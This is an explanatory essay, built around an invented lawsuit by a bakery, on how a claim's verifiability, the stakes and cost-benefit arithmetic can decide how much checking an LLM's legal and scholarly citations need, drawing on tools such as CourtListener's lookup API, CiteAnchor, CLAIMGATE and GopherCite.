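# Using the verifiability of a claim to decide how much checking a model's answer needs

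## What makes a claim checkable, and when a check is worth its cost

A large language model's answer may contain dozens of claims, each a single statement that could be true or false by itself. Models get some claims wrong, and a false claim tends to look just like a true one. Readers rarely have time to check every claim with equal care. One way to decide how much checking a claim gets is by its verifiability, or how easy it is to check.

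Software can confirm within a second that a court case exists. A lawyer may need an hour to work out whether the case supports the argument that relies on it, and nobody can confirm today how a judge will rule next month. It isn't obvious that these differences in ease of checking should decide where the effort goes, because the easiest claims to check are not always the ones that do the most harm when they are wrong.

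Law is a good field for studying this because its records are extensive and its failures are public. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin tracks court decisions around the world that deal with material invented by AI. By November 2026 he had found more than 2,000, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), and licensed lawyers were involved in more than 800 of them.

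Suppose a bakery is suing a supplier that delivered its ovens six weeks late, and the bakery's lawyer asks a model for a short memo. The dispute, the case and the other details are invented. The memo contains eight claims.

| Claim in the memo | What it takes to check |
|---|---|
| Citation: *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* is a 2005 appeals court decision, at a given volume and page | Look up the volume and page in a case database and compare the name. Seconds. |
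| Quotation: the opinion contains the words "a promised date is a term of the bargain" | Get the text of the opinion and search it. Seconds, if the text is online. |
| Page number: those words are on page 124 | Find a copy that keeps the page breaks of the official printed volume. Often this means a paid database. |
| Docket date: the supplier moved to dismiss the suit on March 3 | Open the docket, the court's list of filings. About a minute. |
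| Holding: *Harlow* lets a buyer recover lost profits for delay alone | Read the opinion, then find out whether later courts overturned it. Perhaps an hour of a lawyer's time. |
| Cause: the delay made the bakery's sales fall that spring | Compare the accounts with earlier years and with similar shops. Possibly an expert witness, whom the other side's expert will contradict. |
| Prediction: the judge will deny the motion | Wait for the ruling. Until then, look at how the judge decided similar motions. |
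| Recommendation: the bakery should refuse a $40,000 settlement | Settle the other claims as far as possible, then ask how much risk the owner is willing to bear. |

In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents will increasingly come with a checklist of properties that language models have verified. For a legal memo, he lists the accuracy of the citations. In the bakery's memo, that would cover the citation, the quotation and the page number, but not the owner's decision.

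### Four questions about a cited source

A lawyer who asks whether the *Harlow* citation is "right" could be asking whether the case exists, whether the quotation matches the text of the opinion, whether the case supports the claim, or whether the claim is true.

An existence check establishes only whether the source is real and its details match the record. A support check compares the source's content with what the memo attributes to it. Neither check establishes that the claim is true. *Harlow* might be fabricated while another case does allow lost profits for delay, which would make the legal claim true and the citation worthless. Or *Harlow* might be real, correctly quoted and on point, but a higher court might have overturned it in 2011. Hicks lists that mistake separately and names a different remedy for it, a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case.

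In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson group the five kinds of citation error they found in court filings by what is needed to detect them. A database lookup can identify two kinds: citations to cases that do not exist, and citations whose volume and page lead to a different case from the one named. The other three, wrong page numbers, misquotations and misrepresented holdings, require access to the opinion.

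How hard an error is to catch also depends on who or what is checking. *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, an article in Advocate Magazine, describes citing a real case that does not support the point as a subtle problem, because the citation survives a database search and even a quick skim. The article considers an invented but plausible quotation from a real, relevant case the hardest error to detect. A lawyer reading for sense is likely to accept such a quotation because it sounds like the judge, but a program with the text of the opinion can show almost immediately that the words are missing. Judging whether the holding supports the bakery depends on the lawyer's reading.

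### Cost, speed, records and decisiveness

A claim is checkable if a practical procedure would usually reveal an error in it. Checkability is a matter of degree and depends on several factors.

Checks that take little effort are often fast, but not always. The memo's prediction takes almost no effort to check, but the result isn't available until the judge rules, and by then the bakery has already accepted or refused the settlement. The late result is still useful to anyone tracking the accuracy of the model's forecasts. Citation lookup is both easy and fast. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that lets programs query CourtListener, the non-profit's free case database. The service accepts up to 250 citations in one request and allows 60 a minute, enough to look up the citations in most briefs within minutes.

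A lookup is also limited by what its database covers. CourtListener's database has 18,119,492 citations but is incomplete, and the service does not look up statutes or law journals. Its documentation distinguishes a string that only resembles a citation, such as "33 Umbrella 422", from a well-formed citation that is absent from the database. The absent citation may be fabricated, or it may refer to a real case that nobody has added, so "unresolved" is the sensible label until someone looks further. Even a successful search can be ambiguous. For example, "1 H. 150" could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York, and the search returns two different cases.

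How easily a claim can be checked depends on the records available to the checker. Lawyers call a citation to an exact page a pinpoint citation, or pincite, and few claims are more mechanical to check. But free databases often lack the official page numbers, and Liu and colleagues attribute an AI checker's poor performance on wrong page numbers to this gap rather than to any lack of ability in the model. The same citation could be trivial to check for a law firm with a database subscription and nearly impossible for someone without a lawyer.

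Checks also differ in how much they settle. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. It is possible to see that the answer must end in 7 without doing the whole calculation. This test rules out 138 but not 137, which is also wrong. They call such a test a certificate. Failing it proves an answer wrong, but passing it doesn't rule out errors the test can't detect. Some certificates detect every error. For example, if a system of equations can have only one solution, substituting a proposed solution back into it exposes any mistake.

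The last-digit test is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and gives the same result each time. A deterministic check isn't necessarily decisive. Citation lookup is also deterministic, but how much it settles depends on the question. If the search finds *Harlow* under the right name, the case exists, but if the search fails, the case may still exist. A successful search provides no useful evidence about whether *Harlow* helps the bakery.

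In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use "weak verification" for checks that take few resources but can be wrong, and "strong verification" for checks that take more and count as the final word. They point out that a weak check can return perfectly calibrated scores and still be useless. Suppose 95% of a model's claims are correct and a checker gives every claim a score of 95%. The scores are accurate on average but don't help find the incorrect 5%. To be useful, a weak check needs to give scores that are often near 0 or 1.

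### Is checking easier than producing?

The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku takes time to fill in but only a moment to check. A large website takes a team of engineers years to build, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Much of the optimism about checking AI output rests on this asymmetry.

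Wei acknowledges that some tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Someone can describe a new diet in a few words, but testing it might take years. The memo is like the essay because the model can write it in under a minute, but checking all eight claims would take days.

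People can make claims easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. A case database does the same for citations, because somebody collects the records once and everyone can search them afterward, but no comparable collection exists for checking why a bakery had a bad spring.

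Wei, who is mainly interested in training, argues that a task is easier to train AI on when people agree about what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the checks track quality closely, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Someone checking a memo has little use for the ranking, but the other conditions matter to them as much as to an AI lab.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes the intuition that checking is easier than generating to a skewed sample. He thinks it comes from the class of problems called NP, which are, roughly, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

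Several commenters under Wentworth's post thought this proved little about everyday work. One noted that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that auditors often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort the fraud took. If a program is so convoluted that nobody can tell whether it halts, the customer can ask for a clearer one. Another commenter argued that although the halting example allows the producer to hand over a bare program, a checker can insist on a proof as well, and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

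One objection to the claim that checking work is easier than producing it concerns adversaries. On this view, reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to find every flaw, and the same is true of detecting fraud. When someone is searching for an input that will fool the checker, the checker has to be right about every possible input, because one mistake is enough for the adversary to succeed. For example, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The defender of checking answered that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a problem, which is much easier to achieve than catching every problem.

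The lower standard seems right for the bakery's memo, because a lawyer gains from a check that catches most fake citations even if it misses a few. But a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not hold for errors that a person or a training process has selected because they pass the check.

### Expensive to check, or no agreed answer

Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, distinguishes two kinds of tasks that are hard to check. Some have no objective standard, such as judging whether a poem is beautiful. Others have a right answer, but checking it takes almost as much work as doing the task, as with translation or extracting one number from each of a million irregular PDF files. Spending more money on checking helps only with the second kind. A common remedy is to have a second model check the first, but Yang doubts that this adds much, since the second model has no obvious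 advantage if checking is nearly as hard as solving.

The memo's claim that the delay reduced sales can be checked, but doing so takes a lot of work. The claim is either true or false, and better accounts and a better economist would bring the parties closer to knowing which. The recommendation rests partly on facts, such as the odds of winning and the likely damages, and partly on how the owner feels about losing the $40,000 on offer. Two owners with identical facts could reasonably decide differently. The part that depends on the owner's attitude to risk has no detection rate, because it contains no error for a check to detect. The practical course is to check the factual parts and leave the rest to the owner.

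People can sometimes judge a claim quickly even when they don't agree on the answer. Cunningham says it takes little effort to verify whether a joke is funny, because the standard is human judgment and readers can use their own. He contrasts this with properties that depend on facts about the outside world, such as whether a medical treatment works, which take a lot of effort to check.

### The decision rule

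Factory managers had to decide how much to check long before language models existed. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one incoming part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The rule is to inspect every part if the fraction of defective parts is above k₁/k₂, and none if it is below.

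In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would therefore break even at a defect rate of 1 in 100, but the actual rate was 0.00015. By testing every circuit, the company lost about $0.296 on each, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. At a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 was enough to justify checking everything.

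Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect and never condemns a good part. Checks on a model's claims do neither reliably, so the rule needs more terms. The net value of a check is

**p·d·L − c − r·[p·d + (1 − p)·f]**

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong in the way the check tests for. The detection rate d, also called recall, is the share of false claims that the check flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of correct claims that it flags. L, the stakes, is the loss if someone relies on the claim when it is false. Running the check costs c, and handling a flag costs r, whether or not the flag is right.

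The first term, p·d·L, is the expected loss that the check prevents. The term in square brackets is the chance of a flag of either kind. With d = 1 and r = 0, the check is worth doing when p is greater than c/L, which is Deming's rule again. The formula assumes that a caught error does no harm and that a missed error does no more harm than it would have without the check.

Suppose the citation lookup on the memo has p = 0.02, d = 0.95, f = 0.05, c = $0.01 and r = $5. Suppose also that a lawyer's reading of *Harlow* has p = 0.05, d = 0.95 and c = $50, with f and r set to zero for simplicity. The values of p differ because the lookup tests whether the case exists and the reading tests whether it supports the claim.

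| Check | Net value at L = $10,000 | Net value at L = $20 | Pays when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | $189.65 | $0.03 | about $18 |
| Lawyer's reading | $425.00 | −$49.05 | about $1,053 |

At $10,000 both checks are worth their cost, and the slow, expensive reading is worth more than twice as much as the cheap lookup. At $20 the lookup barely breaks even and the reading costs more than it saves. The lookup's margin is small at $20 mostly because of the $0.34 of expected time spent handling flags, most of them false. The search itself costs a penny.

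That results from the base rate, the share of examined items that are false. With a base rate of 2%, the lookup flags 1.9% of all citations correctly and 4.9% wrongly. Its precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, is only 28%. Precision rises with the base rate, even if the checker stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, by now an old model, fabricated 6.57% of its citations on a set of legal drafting tasks. At that rate, the same hypothetical lookup would have a precision of 57%.

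For this reason, a checker can look more precise on a test collection than it is on real documents. The benchmark in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) contains 1,107 false citations out of 4,499. The researchers chose this proportion for balance and say that it does not match real documents. With that proportion, the invented checker's precision would be 86%. Someone who relied on this figure for ordinary filings would underestimate the number of false alarms.

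Stakes are easier to estimate in law than in most fields. The New York State Bar Association reports in *Beyond the Mirage* that a lawyer in the New York case *LeTennier* was sanctioned $5,000 for misconduct involving fabricated authorities and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. In a separate case, a federal court in New York punished misconduct with a default judgment, which could cost far more than a fine. A $10,000 loss is therefore a reasonable guess for a filed brief, while the $20 figure would suit a student's private notes on the same case.

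The rule can also compare one check with another. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive such a condition for chains of AI agents that pass work to each other. Ignoring new errors that the agents introduce, a more expensive check is worth buying only if its extra cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance of an error, times the extra share of errors it catches. Suppose a $10 skim of *Harlow* would catch 60% of misstatements, and the $50 reading would catch 95%. The extra $40 is worth spending once the loss from an error exceeds about $2,290. Their results come from mathematics and simulation rather than deployed systems, but their model accounts for something the simple formula leaves out, which is that a cheap check can degrade without anyone noticing. As suspicion of a fault grows, the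 best policy may be to switch to a more reliable check, or to stop checking if the more reliable one costs too much.

This requires estimates of p, d and L, and p is probably the hardest to estimate. Deming's rule applies to one kind of part from a stable process, and a factory that stops inspecting every part must still sample enough to know that the process remains stable. A model, however, makes different kinds of claims. The docket date and the causal claim have different error rates, and both rates may change when the developer updates the model. L can also be hard to estimate, for instance when the harm is to someone's health. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes another method, in which the user sets maximum rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, and an algorithm looks for the cheapest choice of checkers that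 stays within them.

A fixed budget affects which checks to do more than any of these refinements. Suppose the lawyer has $100 to check a brief with 40 citations, with $10,000 at stake on each and the same invented rates. Looking up all 40 costs about $14, including the handling of flags, and prevents an expected loss of $7,600. The remaining money pays for one careful reading of a case, which prevents another $475 of expected loss, so the lookups clearly come first. But reading all 40 cases would cost $2,000 and prevent an expected loss of $19,000, so a lawyer without a fixed budget should do both.

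Checkability matters most when the stakes are low, because only cheap checks are then worth doing, or when the budget is fixed, because cheap checks are then done first. It matters little when the stakes are high and there is money to spend. Much of the disagreement about where checking effort should go is about which term of the rule matters most. Some people want software to settle whatever it can, because c, the cost of a check, has become so small. Others want models to write answers in a form that lowers c and raises d, the chance that a check catches an error, for claims that are expensive to check today. A third group wants to estimate p, the probability of error, for each claim and check where the model's confidence is low. Those who favor checking everything emphasize L, the loss from an error, and doubt that anyone knows p well enough to skip a claim.

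## The case for letting software settle what it can

Suppose the bakery's lawyer doubts the memo, asks a second language model whether the citations are right, and gets a yes. It is hard to know how reliable that answer is. The second model may have treated a fabricated case as real because the name sounded plausible, or attributed to an opinion something it doesn't contain. If the two models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that the citations are right.

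People who favor using software wherever it can settle a question think the lawyer used the wrong kind of checker. Ordinary code can check whether the volume and page lead to a case called *Harlow v. Dunmore Freight* and whether the quoted words appear in the opinion. It gives the same answer every time, so asking a model only adds uncertainty. On this view, questions with exact answers should get exact checks, and models and people should judge whatever remains. Its supporters accept models as judges but want to give them a narrower question and better evidence, such as one passage and one claim that the passage may or may not support.

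Exact checks take few resources to run, and people can trace their failures. If a rule wrongly approves a citation, an engineer can see which test the citation passed and add another. It is harder to tell whether a model that made the same mistake misread the source, relied on memory or reacted to the wording of the request.

Hicks lists four kinds of mistake in AI-written legal work and what catches each one. A database lookup catches a fake citation, and a citator catches a case that a later court has overturned. Catching a misstated case takes a careful reading. Recognizing a weak argument, such as one that concedes a point the client didn't need to give up, takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Of the eight claims in the bakery's memo, software can settle the citation, the quotation and the docket date, plus the page number if it has the right database. The other four still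 need a person, and nothing in this view justifies giving them less attention.

### From extraction to a label

The software first has to find what it will check. Free Law Project's free program Eyecite extracts legal citations from text, including back-references such as "id." and "supra," which point to a source cited earlier. For scholarly references, which are messier, the checker in *CiteCheck* (2026) uses fixed rules to split each reference into title, authors, year and identifiers, and calls a language model only when the rules fail. The software also has to extract quotations and pair them with their sources, as Thomson Reuters' *Verify Quotations with QuoteRight* describes for a commercial legal product.

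Next the software follows any identifier, a code that should lead to exactly one work, such as the DOI that publishers assign to an article. It must check that the code leads to the cited work, not just that it leads somewhere. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CiteAnchor*, studied 171 false references for which they could not establish a single real source. Of these, 39 carried an identifier from the preprint server arXiv, and 35 of those identifiers were valid. All 35 would have passed a test of whether the link works, but none led to a paper with the cited title.

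So the software also compares each field of the reference with the record it found. CiteAnchor labels each field a match, a conflict or "missing," which means the evidence can't settle it. For titles, the program calculates the number of shared words as a fraction of the longer title's length and as a fraction of the shorter one's. If a reference gives "Late Delivery and Lost Profits" and the record has "Late Delivery and Lost Profits in Equipment Sales," the shared words make up 5/8 of the longer title but all of the shorter one, which suggests a shortened title rather than a different work. Databases often cut author lists short, so extra names in a reference count as a conflict only if two independent records show that those people aren't authors. The checker in *HALLMARK* (2026) has a table of aliases for 17 major machine-learning venues, so it treats "NIPS" and "NeurIPS" as the same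 conference.

Such rules involve a lot of judgment. For example, programmers had to decide how different two titles may be and still count as a match. But they made that decision once, in advance, and anyone can inspect it.

After matching any quotations, the software labels each item "verified" if it passed the required checks, "rejected" if it failed at least one, or "unresolved" if the software lacked the information to decide. Each label applies only to the question being checked, so the software can verify that a citation exists but leave unresolved whether it supports the claim.

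Claims that software can't settle go to a model or a person. In CiteAnchor's main test, fixed rules made the final decision on 2,692 of 3,356 references, or 80%, and a model decided the other 664. The model saw one candidate record at a time, with the disputed fields highlighted, and the majority of three answers counted. The whole run cost about $12, or a third of a cent per reference. Tong and colleagues also gave the same model the same records and asked for one overall judgment on each reference. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.841 with the fixed rules to 0.643 without them. The two versions also had different instructions, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to removing the rules.

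Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a similar sequence for court filings. The tool extracts the case citations, checks that they are authentic, then checks whether they support the document. The team tried it on 26 public filings with false citations, and it needs about eight minutes for each document. The software also checks the model's output against rules written by the developers, and makes the model try again until the output complies. This can guarantee that an answer has the right form, but not that it is correct.

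### Looking up a court citation

CourtListener's lookup service shows what an existence check can and can't settle. When *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API* (Lissner, 2024) announced the service, its database held nearly ten million citations, just over half of today's number. A real case that the service couldn't find in 2024 may turn up today, so a failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake.

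A program can send the service about 50 pages of text at a time. Suppose the text contains "576 US 644." The service recognizes this as a citation, corrects the abbreviation to "576 U.S. 644," and returns the record of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. It also returns a numerical status code for each citation. Free Law Project documents five codes, which a checker could translate into labels like this:

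| Code | Meaning | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation leads to a case in the database | Verified, if the case name also matches |
| 300 | The citation fits more than one case | Unresolved until the name picks one out |
| 400 | The text looks like a citation, but no known series of case reports has that name | Rejected as written, though it may be a typing error |
| 404 | The citation is well formed, but the database has no such case | Unresolved |
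| 429 | The request contained too many citations, so the service didn't look this one up | Unresolved, and due for another try |

Careless programming can undo this. Software that treats every status code except 200 as a sign of fabrication would flag citations as invented merely because a lawyer's brief had more than 250 of them.

The case name matters because the service reports success whenever the volume, series and page lead to a case, even one with a different name. The version on CourtListener's website handles one citation at a time, so a lawyer who pastes in a whole brief gets a result only for the first.

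### Matching a quotation

Checking a quotation sounds even simpler, since the software only has to search the opinion for the words. Suppose the invented *Harlow* opinion contains this sentence: "In a sale of machinery, a promised date is a term of the bargain, unless the parties agree otherwise, and a seller who misses it must answer for the loss." The memo quotes "a promised date is a term of the bargain," and a plain search finds it.

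The search fails if the database holds a poor scan. A hyphen may split the word "promised" at the end of a line, and the scanning software may have read "term" as "tenn." *qChecker* (2023), a small script for catching invented quotations, lists both scanning and line-end hyphens as obstacles to a simple search. Software can rejoin the split word by rule, but it can accept "tenn" only by tolerating some mismatch. Scan quality also matters for models. In *AtomCite* (2026), a test of citations to particular pages of documents, the share of supported citations that models recognized rose by 8 to 15 percentage points with better scanning software.

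A plain search also fails on quotations with ellipses. Suppose the memo reads "a promised date is a term of the bargain ... and a seller who misses it must answer for the loss." The *Quote Verification Algorithm* splits the quotation at the dots, searches for each part separately, and can limit the distance between them. Both parts are in the opinion, so the quotation passes. But the dots have replaced "unless the parties agree otherwise," which could decide the case if the bakery's contract called the delivery date an estimate. Limiting the distance wouldn't help, because the missing condition is only five words long.

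Lawyers put brackets around words or letters they have changed, as in "[A] promised date." A matcher that allows any bracketed text to differ would also accept "a promised date is [always] a term of the bargain." Other changes carry no mark where they occur. Many American judges write "(cleaned up)" after a citation to show they have removed clutter from the quotation. Justice Thomas dropped internal quotation marks and brackets this way in a 2021 Supreme Court opinion, *Brownback v. King*, according to the law firm Duane Morris. A checker that requires every character to match would wrongly flag his quotation. The *Bluebook*, the main American citation manual, now allows the note "citation modified" for the same purpose, according to the Arizona State Law Journal.

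Most matchers therefore score similarity. The system in *OpenNovelty* (2026), which assesses whether a research paper's contributions are new, uses the ratio 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. The ratio helps determine a confidence score, and a quotation passes if that score is above 0.6. In *Harlow*, if the memo is accurate but the scan says "tenn" for "term," eight of the nine words match and the ratio is 16/18, or 0.89. If the opinion says that a promised date is *not* a term of the bargain and the memo drops the "not," all nine of the memo's words match and the ratio is 18/19, or 0.95. The harmless scanning error scores lower than the reversal of meaning, so no cutoff on this ratio can accept the first and reject the second. A safer checker would show which words differ and leave any difference beyond punctuation unresolved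 until someone has looked at it.

Software that checks quotations needs to tolerate more formatting differences for some models than for others. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5's quotations matched exactly 99.5% of the time, compared with 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Another 23.9% of Haiku's quotations matched once the software ignored formatting differences such as capital letters and symbols. A quotation can match without fully supporting the claim. Opus 5 gave a matching quotation for 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of them.

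### What a pass is worth

One advocate of exact checks tested the idea in a small simulation. One program picked a citation, a second scored it by fixed rules, and a third accepted or rejected it based on a cutoff score. Every citation started with 100 points and lost points for warning signs such as an old source, a website known for misinformation or conspiracy-theory language. In the first run, all the citations came from sources the author had checked by hand, and the system accepted every one. The second run drew about 48 good citations and 52 fabricated ones. The system rejected 19, all of them fabricated, for a precision of 100%. But it accepted the other 33 fabricated citations, so its detection rate was only 37%.

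That low figure is weak evidence about citation checkers in general, because the author invented the fabricated sources and the rules looked for conspicuous misinformation instead of searching a catalog to see whether a source exists. But the result does show that passing a check can do little to establish that a citation is real, even when every rejection is correct. Of the 81 citations the rules accepted, 33 (41%) were fabricated, compared with 52% before the check.

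In the symbols of the decision rule, the chance that an item is false after it has passed is

**p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]**

The detection rate, d, matters most in this formula, and precision doesn't appear in it. With the previous section's hypothetical lookup, which had a detection rate of 95% and a base rate of 2%, a pass reduces the chance of a fake citation to about 0.1%, low enough to stop worrying about whether *Harlow* exists. But rules that reject well can remove errors from a document without showing that the rest is correct. The lookup passes a misstated case as readily as a correctly stated one, so if the chance that the memo misstates *Harlow* was 5% before the lookup, it is still 5% afterward.

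### Giving the model less to decide

Software can also run exact checks around a question that has no exact answer. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that listens to a conversation, such as a traffic stop, and checks what people say about the law. A small filter first discards speech with no checkable claim. A search then finds the five most relevant rules among 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes and 22 summaries of federal cases.

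A language model fills in a form with four fields. It restates the claim as a plain rule, chooses one of the five retrieved rules or "none," quotes the deciding words, and reports whether the claim and the rule are the same, different or unrelated. The form accepts only those five rules or "none," so the model can't cite an invented statute. Ordinary code then determines the verdict from the model's answers. It turns "same" into "supported" and "different" into "contradicted," and returns "not covered" if the rule is unrelated or the model chose none.

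The researchers tested the program on 141 claims they had not used to develop it. They counted an error as serious if the program labeled a supported claim as contradicted, or the reverse.

| Version | Accuracy | Serious errors | Claims given a definite verdict | Contradicted claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% | 5 | 72% | 66% |
| Model gives the verdict itself | 78.7% | 13 | 77% | 76% |
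| No retrieved rules | 59.6% | 20 | 68% | 75% |
| Ten rules instead of five | 85.1% | 10 | 82% | 78% |
| Larger model | 83.0% | 13 | 82% | 88% |

Having the code decide the verdict instead of the model cut serious errors from 13 to 5, while accuracy stayed about the same. Most of the 13 were true claims that the model labeled false, usually because they contained a phrase like "can't" or "don't need." Restating the claim meant the model didn't have to untangle a double negative.

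Because of this caution, the full system misses a third of the claims that contradict the law, more than any other version in the table. The version with ten rules is right more often overall but makes twice as many serious errors. Forcha and colleagues suggest that those extra errors could be acceptable in a training tool, but not in a tool for drivers or patients. That seems right if a wrong answer at a traffic stop does more harm than no answer. Someone screening a document for a lawyer to read later might prefer the version that catches more.

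The test is limited because the researchers wrote the claims themselves and used only 141. A second test on 148 claims about allergies gave similar results, with 87.8% accuracy and five serious errors. More code would fix some of the remaining errors. In one, the program supported a claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. The researchers note that a simple comparison of the two numbers would have caught this.

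### When the records have gaps

The obvious objection is that records are incomplete. Scholarly databases and CourtListener both lack some real works, so treating every missing item as fabricated will lead to false accusations against honest people. But a checker that approves missing items will also approve fabricated ones, since those aren't in the records either.

Defenders of exact checks answer that the third label, "unresolved," is for this, and that it must never be read as "false" or "fine." CLAIMGATE, for example, answered "not covered" for 39 of the 141 claims. Of those, 16 contradicted the law, 7 agreed with it, and the rules actually left the other 16 open.

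Software can also settle some references but not others. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) used software to score 17,443 references by how closely they matched a record in two databases. The software classed references scoring at least 0.85 as real, those below 0.60 as fabricated, and the rest as unresolved. The researchers then checked 100 references by hand. Of the 35 that the software had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 couldn't be settled by hand either. Of the 33 that it had classed as fabricated, 2 were real.

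Some checkers have no label for references they can't settle. The one in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) confirmed 40,529 of 69,557 references and classed the other 42% as hallucinated. Many of those probably were, since models often invent references when citing from memory. But the 42% also includes any real work missing from the three databases it used, and the label doesn't distinguish that work from invented references.

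The third label, "unresolved", creates work because someone has to deal with the items that receive it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, which used older models without access to search, between 36% and 61% of references ended up unresolved. A reader with that many to check may start accepting them unchecked, as if "unresolved" meant "fine". A second database or a paid subscription can reduce the number.

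How to handle the rest depends on who is asking. The bakery's lawyer shouldn't file a brief that cites *Harlow* until someone has found the opinion, and should drop the citation if nobody can. A law clerk who can't find a case cited in the other side's brief has less evidence to act on. Tong and colleagues warn that even a reference their system labels fake doesn't prove that anyone committed misconduct or that a model wrote it. The clerk can ask the lawyer who cited the case for a copy.

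## The case for writing answers so that they can be checked

How easily a claim can be checked depends partly on how the model writes it. Software can look up *Harlow* only because the memo gives a volume and page. If the memo had said only that courts have long allowed lost profits, the software would have had nothing to look up. Some people therefore want to change how models write.

Suppose the memo quoted the paragraph that establishes *Harlow*'s holding and linked to its place in the opinion. Reading that paragraph might cost $2 of the lawyer's time, instead of $50 for the whole opinion. Even if this caught only 60% of misstatements, at the same invented error rate it would be worth doing whenever a mistake would cost more than about $67. For the full reading, that threshold is $1,053.

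Cunningham suggests that people asking a model any question also ask for a way to verify the answer, as programmers do when they ask for a program and a set of tests. Husain makes a similar case to companies that build AI products in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, arguing that if the developers find an output hard to verify, users probably do too, and some will have to redo the work from scratch.

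### Answers made of quotations

*Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* (Arnold, 2026) takes this idea further than most. Arnold expects models to keep making things up occasionally, and thinks people rarely open the small links in chatbots' answers.

Under Arnold's proposal, a model asked a factual question looks for a primary source, such as a court filing instead of a news story about it. It answers with an exact quotation, enough surrounding text to show what the words mean, and the author's name, and it labels any inference as an inference. The reader can expand the quotation into the full document, with the quoted words highlighted. A fast, cheap model checks that the transcription is accurate, although Arnold thinks ordinary scripts could do some of this. When more is at stake, a stronger model also looks for exact quotations that support or contradict the claim.

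Part of the aim is accountability, because each factual claim would come with a person responsible for it. If the source is one person quoting another, the answer names both.

Arnold also published the instructions that make Claude answer this way. An answer starts with a summary of under 100 characters, followed by a quotation of two to six sentences and a dated link. Claude should preferably quote one continuous passage rather than join fragments with ellipses. A continuous passage would make it harder to drop a phrase like "unless the parties agree otherwise" from the middle. If Claude can't find a source, it should say so.

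One commenter objected that this works only when somebody has already written the fact down at a level the reader can follow. Explanation, synthesis and original reasoning have no obvious equivalent. Arnold agreed that these make up most of what people want from language models. For such requests, the model would retrieve sources, write its explanation, check each claim against the sources and show the sources beside the text.

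That would help with only part of the bakery's memo. Quotations can support the docket date and much of the claim about *Harlow*'s holding. The cause of the lost sales, the prediction and the recommendation would mostly be labeled as inferences. The labels would show the lawyer which claims need careful thought, but wouldn't reduce the time needed to think them through.

Other commenters pointed to copyright. One reported that Claude's standing instructions on its website allowed only one quotation per source, of under 15 words. The invented sentence from *Harlow* has 30 words, so a model under that limit could quote less than half of it and might well leave out the exception. If the large chatbots keep such limits, other companies' tools will have to provide Arnold's format. A commenter who had used the excerpt method liked it anyway, because models' own summaries tended to be vague.

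### GopherCite and human ratings

Researchers were training models to write this way well before Arnold's proposal. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system built on a model with 280 billion parameters. The system is now outdated, but the way it divided the checking is still useful. Software made sure that each quotation was exact, and people judged whether it supported the answer.

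GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search and read the top results. It then wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, separated by special symbols. The software made the model copy the quotation word for word from the page. The system wrote up to 64 candidate answers. A smaller model, called the reward model, scored them, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

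Most of the training text came from the model itself. The researchers showed it a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and paid people to rate them. About 5,000 good answers became the first training set. Raters marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also compared answers in pairs. The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict which answer a rater would prefer and whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

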